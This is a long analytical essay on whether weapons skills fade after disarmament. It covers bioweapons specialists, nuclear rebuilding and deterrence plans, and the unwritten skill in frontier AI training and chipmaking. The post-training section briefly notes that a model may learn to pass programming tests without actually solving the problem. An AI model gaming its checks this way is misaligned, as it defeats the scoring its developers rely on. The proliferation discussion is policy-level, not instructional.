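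Whether this amounts to uninvention depends on the kind of knowledge. The United States has probably lost almost all of its specific experience of developing these weapons, because the people who had it have died or are very old and trained no successors in offensive work. But it still has knowledge of the microbes, since medical research continued throughout. Since 2001 the government has also spent more than $60 billion on biodefence, including research on the agents it considers most likely to be used in an attack. A revived programme could recruit scientists who know far more biology than the founders did in 1943.

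Those recruits would resemble the virologists who joined Vector, except that they would have no experienced weapons scientists to train them. That suggests they would need more than five years, but perhaps much less than the two decades their predecessors described, since they would have better tools and much stronger science. This is a guess, because no one is known to have tried. At most, the United States has uninvented the weapons craft within its own borders, while the surrounding science has made reinvention easier.

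### The Soviet specialists after 1991

The Soviet programme ended in a much less orderly way. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but secretly continued its weapons programme for more than fifteen years after the treaty took effect. According to NTI's *Russia Biological Overview*, considerable uncertainty remains about whether Russia has completely dismantled what it inherited.

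When the Soviet Union broke up, many weapons specialists lost their pay or had too little work. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* reports that about 300 former Biopreparat scientists emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere. Nobody knew how many had gone to countries suspected of wanting biological weapons, though Iran was recruiting aggressively.

The United States and other governments responded by paying former weapons scientists to do peaceful research. The largest scheme, the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, began with nuclear and chemical weapons and expanded to biological facilities in the late 1990s. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits it with making the facilities and their collections of microbes more secure. But most of the program's research projects kept scientists at their old institutes, often working with the same colleagues on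 the same microbes. In her view, this preserved the skills that made the scientists dangerous.

She had originally favoured keeping the scientists where they were, but changed her mind after comparing how different institutes worked. A grant to stay put did little harm where each scientist's knowledge was largely personal, but where knowledge was communal, it could keep a whole weapons team in practice, ready to emigrate together or restart work at home. The scheme also paid people only while they stayed at an approved facility, so anyone who left dropped out of contact. She proposed that the scheme fund less biodefence work and encourage scientists to move into other fields.

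Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's criticism shows that stopping knowledge from spreading and letting it fade can require opposite policies. A government worried about knowledge spreading in the next year has good reason to keep specialists employed where it can monitor them. If it wants the skill to disappear, it has to break up the teams and find their members different work, and some of them may then take what they know elsewhere. She accepts that risk because she thinks a few isolated specialists are much less useful to a foreign programme than an intact team.

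The Soviet case does not yet count as uninvention, because a scientist who was 30 in 1991 is only 65 in 2026. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to work out how quickly people lose weapons expertise, but found that it depends too much on their circumstances to give a figure. She expects that former Soviet weapons scientists who had not done this work for thirty years would recover their skills with time, and more easily than newcomers could acquire them.

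## How easily could a disarmed country rebuild?

No government has yet given up a large, established nuclear arsenal, so nobody has seen one try to rebuild after losing its experts. The nearest evidence comes from Iraq, which tried to get its first bomb by buying what it needed, from American efforts to preserve an unused skill, and from South Africa, which dismantled a small arsenal. Some supporters of disarmament have plans that need rebuilding to be slow, while others have plans that need it to be fast.

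### Why a second attempt would be easier

MacKenzie and Spinardi gave three reasons why rebuilding might be easier than their thesis suggests. A disarmed country would know that the weapon could be built, it could draw on skills that other industries had preserved, and it might settle for a cruder weapon than past programmes tried to make.

People are unlikely to forget that a bomb is possible, however long the hiatus. The effect of this knowledge has been compared to watching an older sibling ride a bicycle. The younger child doesn't learn to ride by watching, but she won't conclude from her first falls that riding is impossible. Similarly, a government will risk far more money on a project it expects to succeed, as the Soviet government did after Hiroshima, and a team will persist through failures that might otherwise have made it give up.

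The nuclear power industry can supply skill as well as material for nuclear weapons, though people who write about their spread usually worry about the material. The industry's staff learn to handle nuclear materials and to predict how neutrons behave in them. Conventional weapons work and mining preserve expertise in explosives. James Tuck, a British physicist at Los Alamos, and the Soviet designer Yuli Khariton had both worked on conventional explosives before they worked on the bomb.

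But these industries can lose skills too. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013), a student paper from the US Air War College, reports that after Germany decided to give up nuclear power, the number of students in the field fell sharply and regulators ran short of the experts they needed to keep the remaining plants safe.

A cruder weapon would be most tempting to a government or terrorist group that could buy stolen uranium or plutonium, because the buyer would have no huge investment in production to protect. But a crude bomb would also be large, like the bombs of 1945, which needed a heavy bomber to carry them.

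### Iraq's purchases

Black-boxing could further reduce the need for skill. By the mid-1990s, anyone could cheaply buy a computer as fast as those the American weapons laboratories had used in the early 1970s, and companies sold software derived from the laboratories' own programs. Much of the specialised equipment that the first weapons programmes had to build themselves was also for sale, though ordering it might attract attention.

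Iraq's nuclear programme before 1991 was close to an experiment on how far such purchases can replace skill, and international inspectors documented it in unusual detail after the Gulf War. MacKenzie wrote in *Wasting Assets* (London Review of Books, 1997) that the programme employed up to 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that the government spared no expense. The staff searched the published literature thoroughly and obtained computer programs relevant to weapons work. They bought equipment from companies from at least seven industrial countries, but after more than a decade they still had not built a bomb.

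Assessments of Iraq's programme identified a lack of skilled people as its main weakness, which slowed the production of uranium and the work on the weapon. The Iraqis had produced at least five designs, and an American weapons designer who reviewed them thought that all were primitive but that each improved on the one before. They had not settled on a practical design, and the one they were considering was so unsafe that an inspector said he wouldn't want to be around if it fell off his desk. The team was evidently learning by trial and error, as earlier teams in other countries had.

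MacKenzie also took the timing of the war as evidence that Iraq was not close to having a nuclear arsenal. If Saddam Hussein had thought in 1990 that his scientists were about to give him one, he would surely have put off invading Kuwait until they had. This assumes that Saddam planned carefully and that his scientists told him the truth.

Iraq had other obstacles besides a lack of skill. In 1981 Israel bombed the reactor that was probably meant to supply Iraq's plutonium, which forced the programme to concentrate on enriching uranium, a harder task. Foreign authorities intercepted some of the programme's orders. Its designers also seem to have wanted a weapon that would fit on a missile, which left them less room for error than the Americans had in 1945. The war then ended the work while it was still progressing, and experts disagreed about how much remained.

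Iraq's experience shows that a rich government cannot count on having a bomb within a few years of buying the equipment and reading the literature. It is weaker evidence about a country that once had nuclear weapons, which would probably start with a stronger engineering industry and its own old records. The computers and machine tools that Iraq bought are also more than 35 years old, and newer ones can do more of the work.

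### What friction is good for

These cautions explain why MacKenzie and Spinardi expected the loss of tacit knowledge only to slow rebuilding. A delay is useful only if someone uses the time, so they also wanted control over uranium and plutonium, and a change in what governments want.

They took their idea of this change from sociologists who study how inventors win allies by altering other people's goals, and thought uninvention would have to involve the same process. They doubted that argument alone would persuade a government that it was safer without nuclear weapons. Somebody would have to create new goals, and new groups with an interest in pursuing them. Policy had concentrated on controlling materials, perhaps because people can see and count them, and had neglected skills and interests.

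Slow rebuilding gives inspectors and intelligence agencies more time to notice it. In their newspaper article, MacKenzie and Spinardi pointed out that American intelligence had monitored South Africa's small, covert programme in reasonable detail. A larger programme that had to build reactors or enrichment plants from nothing would be harder to hide.

A country that had secretly kept some material would not need those plants. MacKenzie noted in the London Review of Books that the United States could not account for 2.8 tons of plutonium. Nobody seriously thought it had been stolen, and the gap in Russia's records was almost certainly much larger. With records this poor, nobody could be sure that a former nuclear power had handed over everything.

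Hidden warheads are less of a danger than hidden material because warheads deteriorate. All sophisticated warheads need tritium, which has a half-life of a little over twelve years. MacKenzie thought that a realistic disarmament agreement would take about twenty years to carry out, by which time an unmaintained warhead would not work properly. Plutonium and enriched uranium last far longer, and the main remaining obstacle for a country that had hidden some would be skill. The country would have to assemble a team and put it through a long series of trials. This would be much easier to conceal than a reactor, so inspectors would have to watch specialists as well as buildings.

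### Weaponless deterrence

The American writer Jonathan Schell built a plan for disarmament on the opposite assumption, that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons. New Paradigms Forum's *Learning to Speak Disarmament in the Language of Security* traces the idea to a conversation Schell had in 1978 with William Shawn of *The New Yorker*. Schell set it out in full in *The Abolition* (1984).

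Schell wanted a way to abolish nuclear weapons without a world government to enforce the ban. He proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation." If every country had disarmed and one secretly started to build an arsenal, the countries it threatened would still know how to build nuclear weapons. They would respond by building their own, and the world would return to something like the old balance of terror. A government that foresaw this would have nothing to gain by cheating. To make the response dependable, Schell would have let countries keep considerable preparations for making nuclear weapons and stay at an agreed level of readiness.

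In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (2010), Christopher Ford, who led American delegations to Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings in 2007 and 2008, examined at length the idea that disarmed countries could respond to one country's rearmament by rearming themselves. He describes a forerunner in the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American government plan under which an international authority would have owned the world's dangerous nuclear plants and deliberately spread them among several countries. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs. In a later version of the idea, from 1993, two RAND analysts wrote of major powers that could rebuild hundreds of weapons, or even one or two thousand, within months.

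Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, doubted that a country could stay ready to rebuild for long. He cited the United States' trouble in resuming production of plutonium cores and recovering Fogbank, which suggested that relearning a specialised technique after abandoning it can be "terribly difficult". He also expected that good scientists and technicians would be hard to keep in an industry that the government was deliberately leaving idle. The programme would be expensive and out of sight, and would compete for money with forces that the country used every day. Sceptics asked how the American laboratories could keep their skills without any warheads in service, since they had struggled to do so with thousands.

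If skill depends on practice, a country that wants to stay ready to rebuild has to keep practising. Ford accepted that this would require repeated exercises, but saw that inspectors would have to tell routine practice from the start of real rearmament, and that an exercise held during a crisis could start the race the agreement was supposed to prevent. A treaty would have to allow realistic practice to keep Schell's deterrent from weakening over time, but this would preserve weapons skills in every country that practised.

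Governments could make rebuilding easier by preparing a simpler weapon. An American expert Ford interviewed compared the choice to rebuilding an advanced fighter aircraft from scratch or "just a biplane". Existing American warheads would be very hard to rebuild decades later, because their designers cared more about performance than ease of manufacture. A simpler model would suit a less experienced workforce, and factories could make some of the parts in advance, though a country that wanted to cheat could easily hide a store of them. The country would have to design this weapon before its experts left, which would mean starting a new weapons project while it was disarming. Ford found little sign of interest in planning this.

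The loss of skill therefore helps MacKenzie and Spinardi's case for disarmament and weakens Schell's. MacKenzie and Spinardi can assure a nervous government that its rivals would need years to rearm, while Schell's case depends on that government being able to rearm quickly if a rival cheated. Advocates of disarmament often want to promise both, but both can't be true of countries that have lost about the same amount of skill.

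People who want to keep the weapons can use the same evidence. Buffett warned that the United States might forget how to make nuclear weapons before the nuclear powers had agreed who would give up the last ones. She concluded that, until disarmament was complete, the laboratories should do more to pass on their staff's knowledge. Most of her evidence about which knowledge fades came from MacKenzie and Spinardi, who had offered it as a reason to hope that nuclear weapons could be uninvented.

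### If some countries forget faster than others

Some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on whether countries forget at the same rate. Suppose that a cheating country needs *C* years to rebuild, that the others notice after *D* years, and that they then need *R* years to rebuild themselves. They have *C* − *D* years of warning before the first bomb exists. If they do nothing except rebuild, the cheat then has the world's only nuclear weapons for *R* − (*C* − *D*) years. With made-up figures, and detection after one year in each case, the results are:

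| Situation | Cheat needs | Others need | Warning | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone remembers | 2 years | 2 years | 1 year | 1 year |
| Everyone has forgotten | 8 years | 8 years | 7 years | 1 year |
| Only the cheat remembers | 2 years | 8 years | 1 year | 7 years |

If every country forgets equally, a cheat's monopoly lasts no longer than before, and the other countries have seven years to stop the cheat by diplomacy, sanctions or force. If one country has secretly kept a team in practice, the others get only a year's warning and then face seven years without nuclear weapons of their own. Uninvention is much safer when every country has forgotten, but that is hard to verify because inspectors can't measure what scientists still know.

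In *Weapons Reconstitution and Strategic Stability*, Ford (2011) thought it essentially impossible to make countries rebuild at the same speed. They would start with different warhead designs and different ways of running their industries, and each would have a reason to look for a faster method. Safety law could also affect how fast a country rebuilt. Some American weapons experts told him they doubted the United States could still legally carry out an underground test, although a president might waive the rules in an emergency.

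He also suggested that dictatorships might find it easier to keep up a programme like this for decades. They could plausibly fund it and keep it secret more easily, but it is more doubtful that they could maintain a skilled team, since secrecy and political appointments held back the Soviet and Iraqi biological weapons programmes.

A crisis would also be more dangerous if rival countries could rebuild at different speeds. Ford argued in *Nuclear Deterrence with Unusable Weapons* (Hudson Institute) that a country that expected to rebuild more slowly would have a reason to start sooner. The country in the lead would have some reason to use its first weapons to stop the other from finishing. Either might attack the other's laboratories and factories with conventional weapons before anyone had a bomb. Governments could protect these sites by spreading the work over many locations, but specialists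 who rarely meet would find it harder to stay in practice as a team.

Ford began his project hoping that the ability to rebuild might make abolition acceptable to military planners, but he ended it less optimistic. He still thought this ability could help governments accept smaller arsenals, which is a much easier task because a country that keeps some weapons also keeps people who maintain them.

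### Unmaking a weapons complex

Ritchie treats the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree. At one extreme, a country dismantles its warheads but keeps the parts. Further along, it gives up the factories as well. He would extend the scale to limits on nuclear power, since a country with reactors could rebuild more easily, but he notes that the Non-Proliferation Treaty guarantees the right to peaceful nuclear energy. He concedes that a state willing to ignore time, difficulty and cost could probably rebuild from any point on the scale.

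In his account, a weapons complex holds together only while people keep its materials, skills, organisations and shared beliefs connected. He borrows a distinction between weak and strong decline from research on abandoned technologies. In weak decline, production has stopped but these elements survive, so a government can reconnect them fairly easily. In strong decline, the elements themselves have gone. Factories have been demolished, the people with the skills have died, and perhaps the public has come to regard the weapons with disgust, as it now regards slavery. Sims's prediction about a complete closure of the American complex describes a shift from weak decline to strong.

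Ritchie tested the idea on the United States in the 1990s, when parts of its nuclear weapons complex began to decline although the government had no intention of disarming. The Soviet threat that had justified the arsenal disappeared. Senior officials lost interest, and the Pentagon folded its nuclear agency into a larger one with several other jobs. Officers saw less reason to make a career in the field. When the Rocky Flats plant closed, the country had to stop making one of its submarine warheads, and officials expected that moving the plant's work elsewhere would take at least twelve years. Congress and the laboratories then spent heavily and reversed the decline, so the episode shows how weak decline begins but not whether it would have become strong.

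His second example bears on Schell's plan, because the United States tried to keep a halted activity ready to restart. In 1993 President Clinton ordered that the country always be able to carry out a nuclear test within two to three years. The laboratories kept staff at the Nevada site, ran exercises there, and kept a list of retirees they could call back. A study by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory concluded in 2021 that the country would struggle to meet the deadline, because the test teams had dispersed and most of the equipment had fallen into disuse. John Hopkins, a retired associate director of Los Alamos, wrote that the testing process would have to be "reinvented, not simply resumed".

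The United States' ability to test nuclear weapons faded in under thirty years, even though the country was rich, had working weapons laboratories and had a standing order to preserve that ability. But the order concerned tests with full scientific instruments. According to an official estimate from 2017, the country could carry out a simple test in six to ten months if it waived some of the usual procedures. A simple test might satisfy a government that only wanted to prove it had a working bomb, and Schell's deterrent might require no more than that.

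Ritchie's third example is the former Soviet Union, where the United States helped to dismantle weapons and close plutonium reactors. Russia diluted uranium from retired warheads and sold it as fuel for American power stations. Other schemes tried to find commercial work for scientists in Russia's closed nuclear cities. He concludes that ending a weapons programme takes new agreements, organisations and money, because a weapons complex does not wind down safely by itself. He says the schemes that dealt directly with weapons and materials did better than some of the others. It is easier to verify that uranium has been diluted than that a physicist is out of practice at weapons work.

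### South Africa

South Africa is the closest thing to a real case of disarmament. It built a handful of bombs in secret, took them apart at the start of the 1990s and did not admit to them until 1993. Ritchie cites the political scientist Steven Flank, who described the programme as a large technological system that its makers had assembled and then disassembled.

Loss of skill can explain little of why South Africa has stayed disarmed. Someone who joined the programme at 25 in its last years is only now nearing retirement, so for three decades the government could probably have called many of its bomb-makers back. South Africa's engineers had also gained experience from foreign cooperation on nuclear power. The country kept its nuclear power station but has shown no sign of wanting the weapons again.

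South Africa's experience fits the view in MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article that permanent disarmament is ultimately a political problem rather than a technical one. It also fits Ritchie's emphasis on what the weapons mean to people. But South Africa had only a few weapons and gave them up during a complete change in its political system, so it is a poor guide to a country with thousands of warheads and tens of thousands of people who make their living from them.

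### Do people have to forget a technology to give it up?

Ward Wilson, an American writer who campaigns against nuclear weapons, thinks the argument about forgetting is unnecessary. In *How to Eliminate Nuclear Weapons*, he accepts that nobody can disinvent the bomb, but says that nobody ever disinvents anything. In his view, people abandon a technology when enough of them decide it is dangerous or not very useful.

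Wilson gives the example of the hand mortar, a gun from the 1600s that fired a grenade with a lit fuse. The grenade could explode in the barrel or land among the soldier's own side. No treaty banned hand mortars and nobody had to forget how to make them, but they had little effect on warfare and armies stopped using them. In a talk for the Carnegie Council, Wilson gave the penny-farthing bicycle as another example. An article for the History News Network applies the same point to ideas, using Edward Teller's proposal to dig seaports with hydrogen bombs. Wilson believes that nuclear weapons are also dangerous and nearly useless, and that governments will drop them once voters understand this.

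MacKenzie partly agreed. In the London Review of Books, he called obsolescence the most common way for technologies to disappear. He thought nuclear weapons were already obsolete to a striking extent, because Western armies no longer needed them to stop a Soviet invasion and accurate conventional missiles could soon destroy most military targets. He treated the loss of skill as a separate process that could make disarmament last.

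Wilson's plan still relies on skill to respond to a secret arsenal. If a dictator built one, he argues, every former nuclear power would start to rebuild at once and would probably finish within six months, or perhaps in as little as 90 days. He allows that the time would depend on the terms of the agreement. Countries might manage it if they had kept warhead parts and a trained workforce, but they would have neither if they had really abandoned the technology, as armies abandoned the hand mortar. NNSA needed eight years to recover the ability to make a single material, even though it still had its laboratories and thousands of warheads.

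Ford gives the best reply to Wilson, although he was addressing Schell's plan. A weapon that is useless to one country can be valuable to another. Ford imagines a government that fears a neighbour's much stronger conventional army. It might want nuclear weapons even if it knew that others would rebuild theirs, because it would otherwise face that neighbour without them. A country that hoped to dominate a weaker region might make the same choice. Western conventional superiority, which made nuclear weapons look obsolete to MacKenzie, gives weaker countries a stronger reason to want them.

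A weapon abandoned as useless can also become useful again. The hand mortar failed because nobody could yet make a grenade that exploded on impact. Modern armies have such grenades, and they issue hand-held grenade launchers as ordinary equipment. A new war or a broken alliance could likewise make nuclear weapons useful again. Wilson may well be right that countries will disarm only when they no longer want the weapons. But if a country later changes its mind, its past lack of interest will not delay rebuilding, while a shortage of experienced people will delay it until new ones are trained.

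## How much of the skill behind frontier AI is unwritten?

Nobody has stopped building frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day, so there is no pause to study. The evidence about its tacit knowledge comes from engineers' accounts of their work and from how quickly rivals catch up. Engineers describe learning a good deal of judgment on the job, but competitors have often matched a leading model within months.

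Secrecy makes it harder to tell how much of the skill is unwritten. A company that can't match a rival's model may lack the skill, or the rival may have kept its methods secret. The difference matters for uninvention because secret methods can survive in a company's files after everyone who worked there has died.

### How a frontier model is made

A large language model is a network of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that predicts what comes next in a text. To make one, engineers collect and clean a huge amount of text, and thousands of specialised chips work through it in batches. After each batch, the software measures how wrong the predictions were, a figure called the loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. This stage, called pre-training, can last months. In post-training, engineers make the raw model useful by training it further on good answers, people's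 ratings and tasks whose results a computer can check.

The work draws on at least six kinds of knowledge, each of them partly public, partly secret and partly a matter of skill:

| Layer | Published | Secret but written down | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Basic network designs and many refinements | Unpublished refinements, in company code and reports | Guessing which ideas will still help on a much larger model |
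| Data preparation | Some datasets and filtering methods | Sources, filters and mixtures behind leading models | Spotting text that will harm a model |
| Stable training | Training software, typical settings, a few logs | Settings and failure records from the largest runs | Deciding whether a worrying signal needs action |
| Post-training | General methods | Training tasks, scoring rules and ratings | Noticing when a score rewards the wrong behaviour |
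| Cluster operation | Open-source tools and engineering papers | Monitoring software and repair procedures | Tracing faults among thousands of machines |
| Chipmaking | The physics and the general process | Detailed recipes and machine settings | Finding out why chips come out faulty |

If everyone stopped practising, the skills in the last column would fade first.

### Algorithms and data

The main algorithms are public. Most leading language models are based on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Companies now keep many of their own refinements secret. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big*, an article about a model that OpenAI released in February 2025, listed the model's architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. OpenAI's staff could write all of this down, and presumably have, so the fact that outsiders don't know it is not evidence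 that the knowledge is tacit.

Data preparation leaves more to judgment. In late 2021, researchers at Meta tried to match GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter model OpenAI had announced in May 2020. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how they prepared the training text for their model, OPT-175B. They removed near-duplicate documents and cut a collection of Reddit discussions by about two-thirds, keeping only the longest chain of comments in each. They also left out several parts of the Pile, a public dataset. Trials on a much smaller model had suggested that some of these parts would make training unstable, and the team considered others unsuitable for reasons it did not give. Anyone can copy the list of what Meta used, but a team with different text would have to make its own decisions, though it could run similar trials.

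### Keeping a large run going

Training OPT-175B took about two months on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run by hand at least 35 times and to swap out more than 100 machines. The team estimated that the run restarted automatically at least 70 more times.

At other times the loss shot up when it should have been falling. The engineers then went back to a saved copy of the model, made the training adjustments smaller and carried on. They learned to pick a copy from before certain internal measurements had gone wrong. Some other remedies failed, such as a simpler training method that they abandoned when progress soon stalled. They had taken most of their settings from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 but had changed a few, so they may have caused some of the trouble themselves.

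Meta's engineers recorded what they had learned in a 114-page logbook that covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people, according to *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a post on a machine-learning forum. Meta AI published the logbook in the hope that it would help newcomers to the field. A later team can look up which remedies worked in 2021, but it still needs some experience to tell whether it has the same problem.

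In a recorded conversation about GPT-4.5, OpenAI's engineers described similar judgment on a far larger run. According to *GPT 4.5*, a page of annotated quotations from the conversation, the run needed more chips than any one cluster had. The engineers had to link several clusters and could not reuse exactly the software that had trained GPT-4. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said they were working "at the edge of what we could keep up with". Asked how often something looked really bad and then turned out to be fine, a team member guessed about half the time.

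Deciding which alarms to ignore is much like the nuclear weapons designers' skill of deciding which scratches matter. The engineers also described how they kept pursuing a fault that would have been easy to dismiss because it crashed the run only once in every hundred or thousand steps. An outsider would not learn that habit from reading the code. But the engineers, like the weapons designers, were describing their own expertise, and people seldom understate how hard their work is.

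Some of this skill is already turning into software. OpenAI has built tools that help engineers tell a hardware fault from corrupted data or a bug in the code. Tootoonchian wanted the network to work around its own faults so that his staff would not have to think about them. Once a tool handles a task reliably, newcomers no longer have to learn how to do it. But a training run ten times larger tends to bring new faults, so the unwritten skill is probably concentrated in the largest and most recent runs. A team that only wanted to repeat the results of five years ago would need much less of it.

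### Post-training

Post-training seems to depend more on judgment than on method. Josh McGrath, who works on post-training at OpenAI, discussed it in Latent Space's *[State of Post-Training] From GPT-4.1 to 5.1* (2025). According to the podcast's description, the real innovation now lies in data quality, how far engineers can trust the training signal and making models use fewer words, rather than in optimisation methods.

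Researchers can publish an optimisation method as a few equations. It is harder to explain how to set a good training task, because training reinforces whatever earns a high score. If a programming exercise gives marks for passing tests, a model may learn to pass them without solving the problem, and somebody has to notice. A company can store thousands of finished exercises and scoring rules, but it would still need people who know from experience what goes wrong in order to write new ones for a more capable model.

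### How other teams caught up with GPT-3

In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier studied how long it takes to copy a large language model. He examined nine models, most of them close to GPT-3 in design and ability. He found that Meta announced OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3, 23 months after GPT-3 was published. The only other group he knew to have tried, an independent collective called EleutherAI, had not succeeded.

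Cottier judged that the cost of computing was the largest cause of the delay, followed by the difficulty of finding people with the right experience. Data and algorithms hardly held anyone back, since the data was cheap by comparison and most of the ideas were public. He estimated that OpenAI had spent about $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial and error, and that Meta spent about $6 million two years later. Much of the saving came from better chips. Meta's core team was also smaller, with 11 people compared with OpenAI's 25.

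Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for inexperience. A group with about $2 million to spend on computing would have had money for hardly any mistakes, so it would have needed people and equipment that only the top three to seven laboratories had. With about $10 million, it could have managed with four people who averaged six months of relevant experience each. By comparison, a new nuclear weapons designer needed about five years to become useful. The comparison is rough, because Cottier was studying what it took to copy a model two years after its makers had described it, with free software to help. His figures are also one researcher's estimates, with wide margins of error.

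DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power to build something like GPT-3. Cottier thinks they lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful. DeepMind had a better model within seven months of GPT-3's publication. News that the approach worked had much the same effect as Hiroshima had on the Soviet bomb project, and people would remember throughout any ban that it worked.

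Meta's success was also less complete than the 23-month figure suggests. Cottier counted a model as a copy only if it scored within 2 per cent of the original on the same tests. On average, OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 when the prompt contained no worked examples, but it fell behind when the prompt contained one or more. Either Meta's team still lacked something that OpenAI's team knew, or, as Zhang and colleagues suspected, the two teams had tested their models differently.

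### Measuring the "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much a company's own knowledge is worth. They compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 by their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. Their statistical model has this form:

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C* + *period* + *company* + *remainder*

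Here *y* is a model's score, *C* is the computing used to train it, and *b* measures how much extra computing raises the score. The *period* term captures progress that every company shares, and the *company* term captures the secret sauce. Dividing a company's term by *b* and raising 10 to that power gives its advantage as a multiple of computing. With *b* at about 0.79, DeepSeek's term of 0.28 means that a typical small developer would need 2.3 times as much computing to match its results. For Microsoft, whose term is 1.41, the multiple is about 60.

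These advantages matter most for small, efficient models. Mertens and colleagues found that computing accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance among the most capable models. The computing used for the top model grew roughly 5,000-fold over the period, a much larger gain than any other improvement.

These results don show that anyone with enough chips can build a frontier model, because the study includes only models that somebody finished. It leaves out any company that bought an enormous cluster and could not keep it running, so it counts the skill of managing a very large run as part of the effect of computing. The company term, by contrast, includes more than unwritten skill. It combines secret methods, better data, help from other models and engineering talent, and the study doesn't separate the unwritten part from the rest. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are also imprecise,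 partly because outsiders have to guess how much computing those companies used, and their true advantage over small developers could be zero.

Differences within companies may be more revealing. After allowing for computing power and release date, models near the top of a typical developer's range used computing power about 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. Some of these models were built for special purposes, which a general exam measures poorly. But the gap also suggests that experienced teams can't always repeat their own best work.

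### What companies pay for

The market for researchers suggests companies value what is in people's heads. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's technology chief, said Altman had exaggerated how many people received such offers.

Even if such sums are real, they are weak evidence of tacit knowledge. A company may be paying for judgment, but it may also want someone who remembers a rival's secrets, or to deprive the rival of a leader. High spending on computing can also justify high pay. Cottier estimated that a typical project to build a model like GPT-3 spent about 16 times as much on computing as on salaries. If a company spends $10 billion on computing, an engineer who makes that computing 1 per cent more productive saves $100 million, even if many people could learn the skill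 in a year.

The law gives slightly better evidence. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), an article on AI policy, notes that confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not stop people from taking general expertise to a new job. Employees can therefore take the unwritten part of their work to a competitor more freely than the rest. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) reviews earlier research showing that firms gain technical know-how by hiring engineers from more knowledgeable firms, and that limits on changing jobs reduce this learning. We would expect this if documents left out some of the know-how, though new hires can also bring secrets they remember from their old firm.

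### How far behind are open models?

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give the most regular measure of how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI, an AI research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability. In May 2026 its researchers Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson reported that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis covering January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at three months.

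Followers have managed this with far less computing. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index. GPT-5, released five months earlier, scored 150. Epoch AI's estimates, which are speculative for GPT-5, suggest that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with less than a tenth of the computing used to train GPT-5.

Other comparisons give a longer lag. In Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, found that open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. DeepSeek released R1, the first really capable open reasoning model, four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, but R1 did not fully catch up.

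These figures reflect more than skill. Followers read the leaders' papers and hire their staff. They can also train on a rival model's answers (distillation), which raises their scores without their finding out how the rival built it. All three would shorten the lag even if the unwritten skill were hard to acquire from scratch. A shortage of chips lengthens it, however skilled the engineers are. The figures also depend on release dates, so they miss any time a company spends testing a finished model before release.

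The companies in these comparisons had also been training models the whole time, so the lag measures how quickly one practising team can follow another. The British and French defence laboratories that built their own advanced lasers within six months of the Canadians were in a similar position. The lag between AI companies is good evidence that no single company has irreplaceable know-how, but it can't show how well a team would do if everyone had stopped training models forty years earlier.

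### Training runs and bomb tests

A team starting again after a long break would find AI much easier to relearn than nuclear weapons design. During the Cold War, a nuclear test could take several years to prepare, and it destroyed the device. An AI researcher can run a small experiment overnight, change one setting and run it again the next day. The software records almost everything, and the researcher can return to an earlier saved copy when a run goes wrong. The method is a program that one laboratory can send to another. It doesn't depend on undocumented adjustments like those that welders made to each F-1 rocket engine.

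Researchers can also learn a good deal about large training runs from small ones. Meta trained eight smaller models as well as OPT-175B, the smallest with 125 million parameters. Across many such models, the loss falls predictably as computing increases, so researchers can fit a curve to small runs and estimate the loss of a large one. OpenAI's staff said in the GPT-4.5 conversation that they could predict the loss but found its connection with intelligence mysterious. Weapons designers had a similar problem with their computer codes, but they could explode each device only once, while an AI team can test a finished model thousands of times.

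Only the largest training runs are at all like full-scale nuclear tests. They cost so much that even a rich company attempts few of them, and some faults do not appear at any smaller scale. OpenAI carried out several very large trial runs to reduce the risk of the GPT-4.5 run, much as bomb-makers tested components before committing their plutonium. Early in the GPT-4.5 run, its engineers estimated that it could take as long as two years, and the estimate fell as they fixed problems. Someone who had trained only small models would have had little idea what to fix.

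Relearning would therefore probably go in stages. Capable programmers with modern chips could teach themselves to train small models fairly quickly, even without surviving papers, surviving code or help from AI systems. They would then have to work up through progressively larger runs, facing the same faults at each size as their predecessors. Cottier's estimates suggest that money and chips would limit them more than a lack of skill for much of this process, though nobody has tried to relearn the work in isolation.

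### Chipmaking

Chipmaking is much closer to weapons manufacturing in its reliance on unwritten skill. An advanced processor goes through hundreds of steps, and a tiny variation in any of them can ruin it. Manufacturers guard their recipes, but a recipe alone is not enough to make working chips. The makers of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, ran into the same problem.

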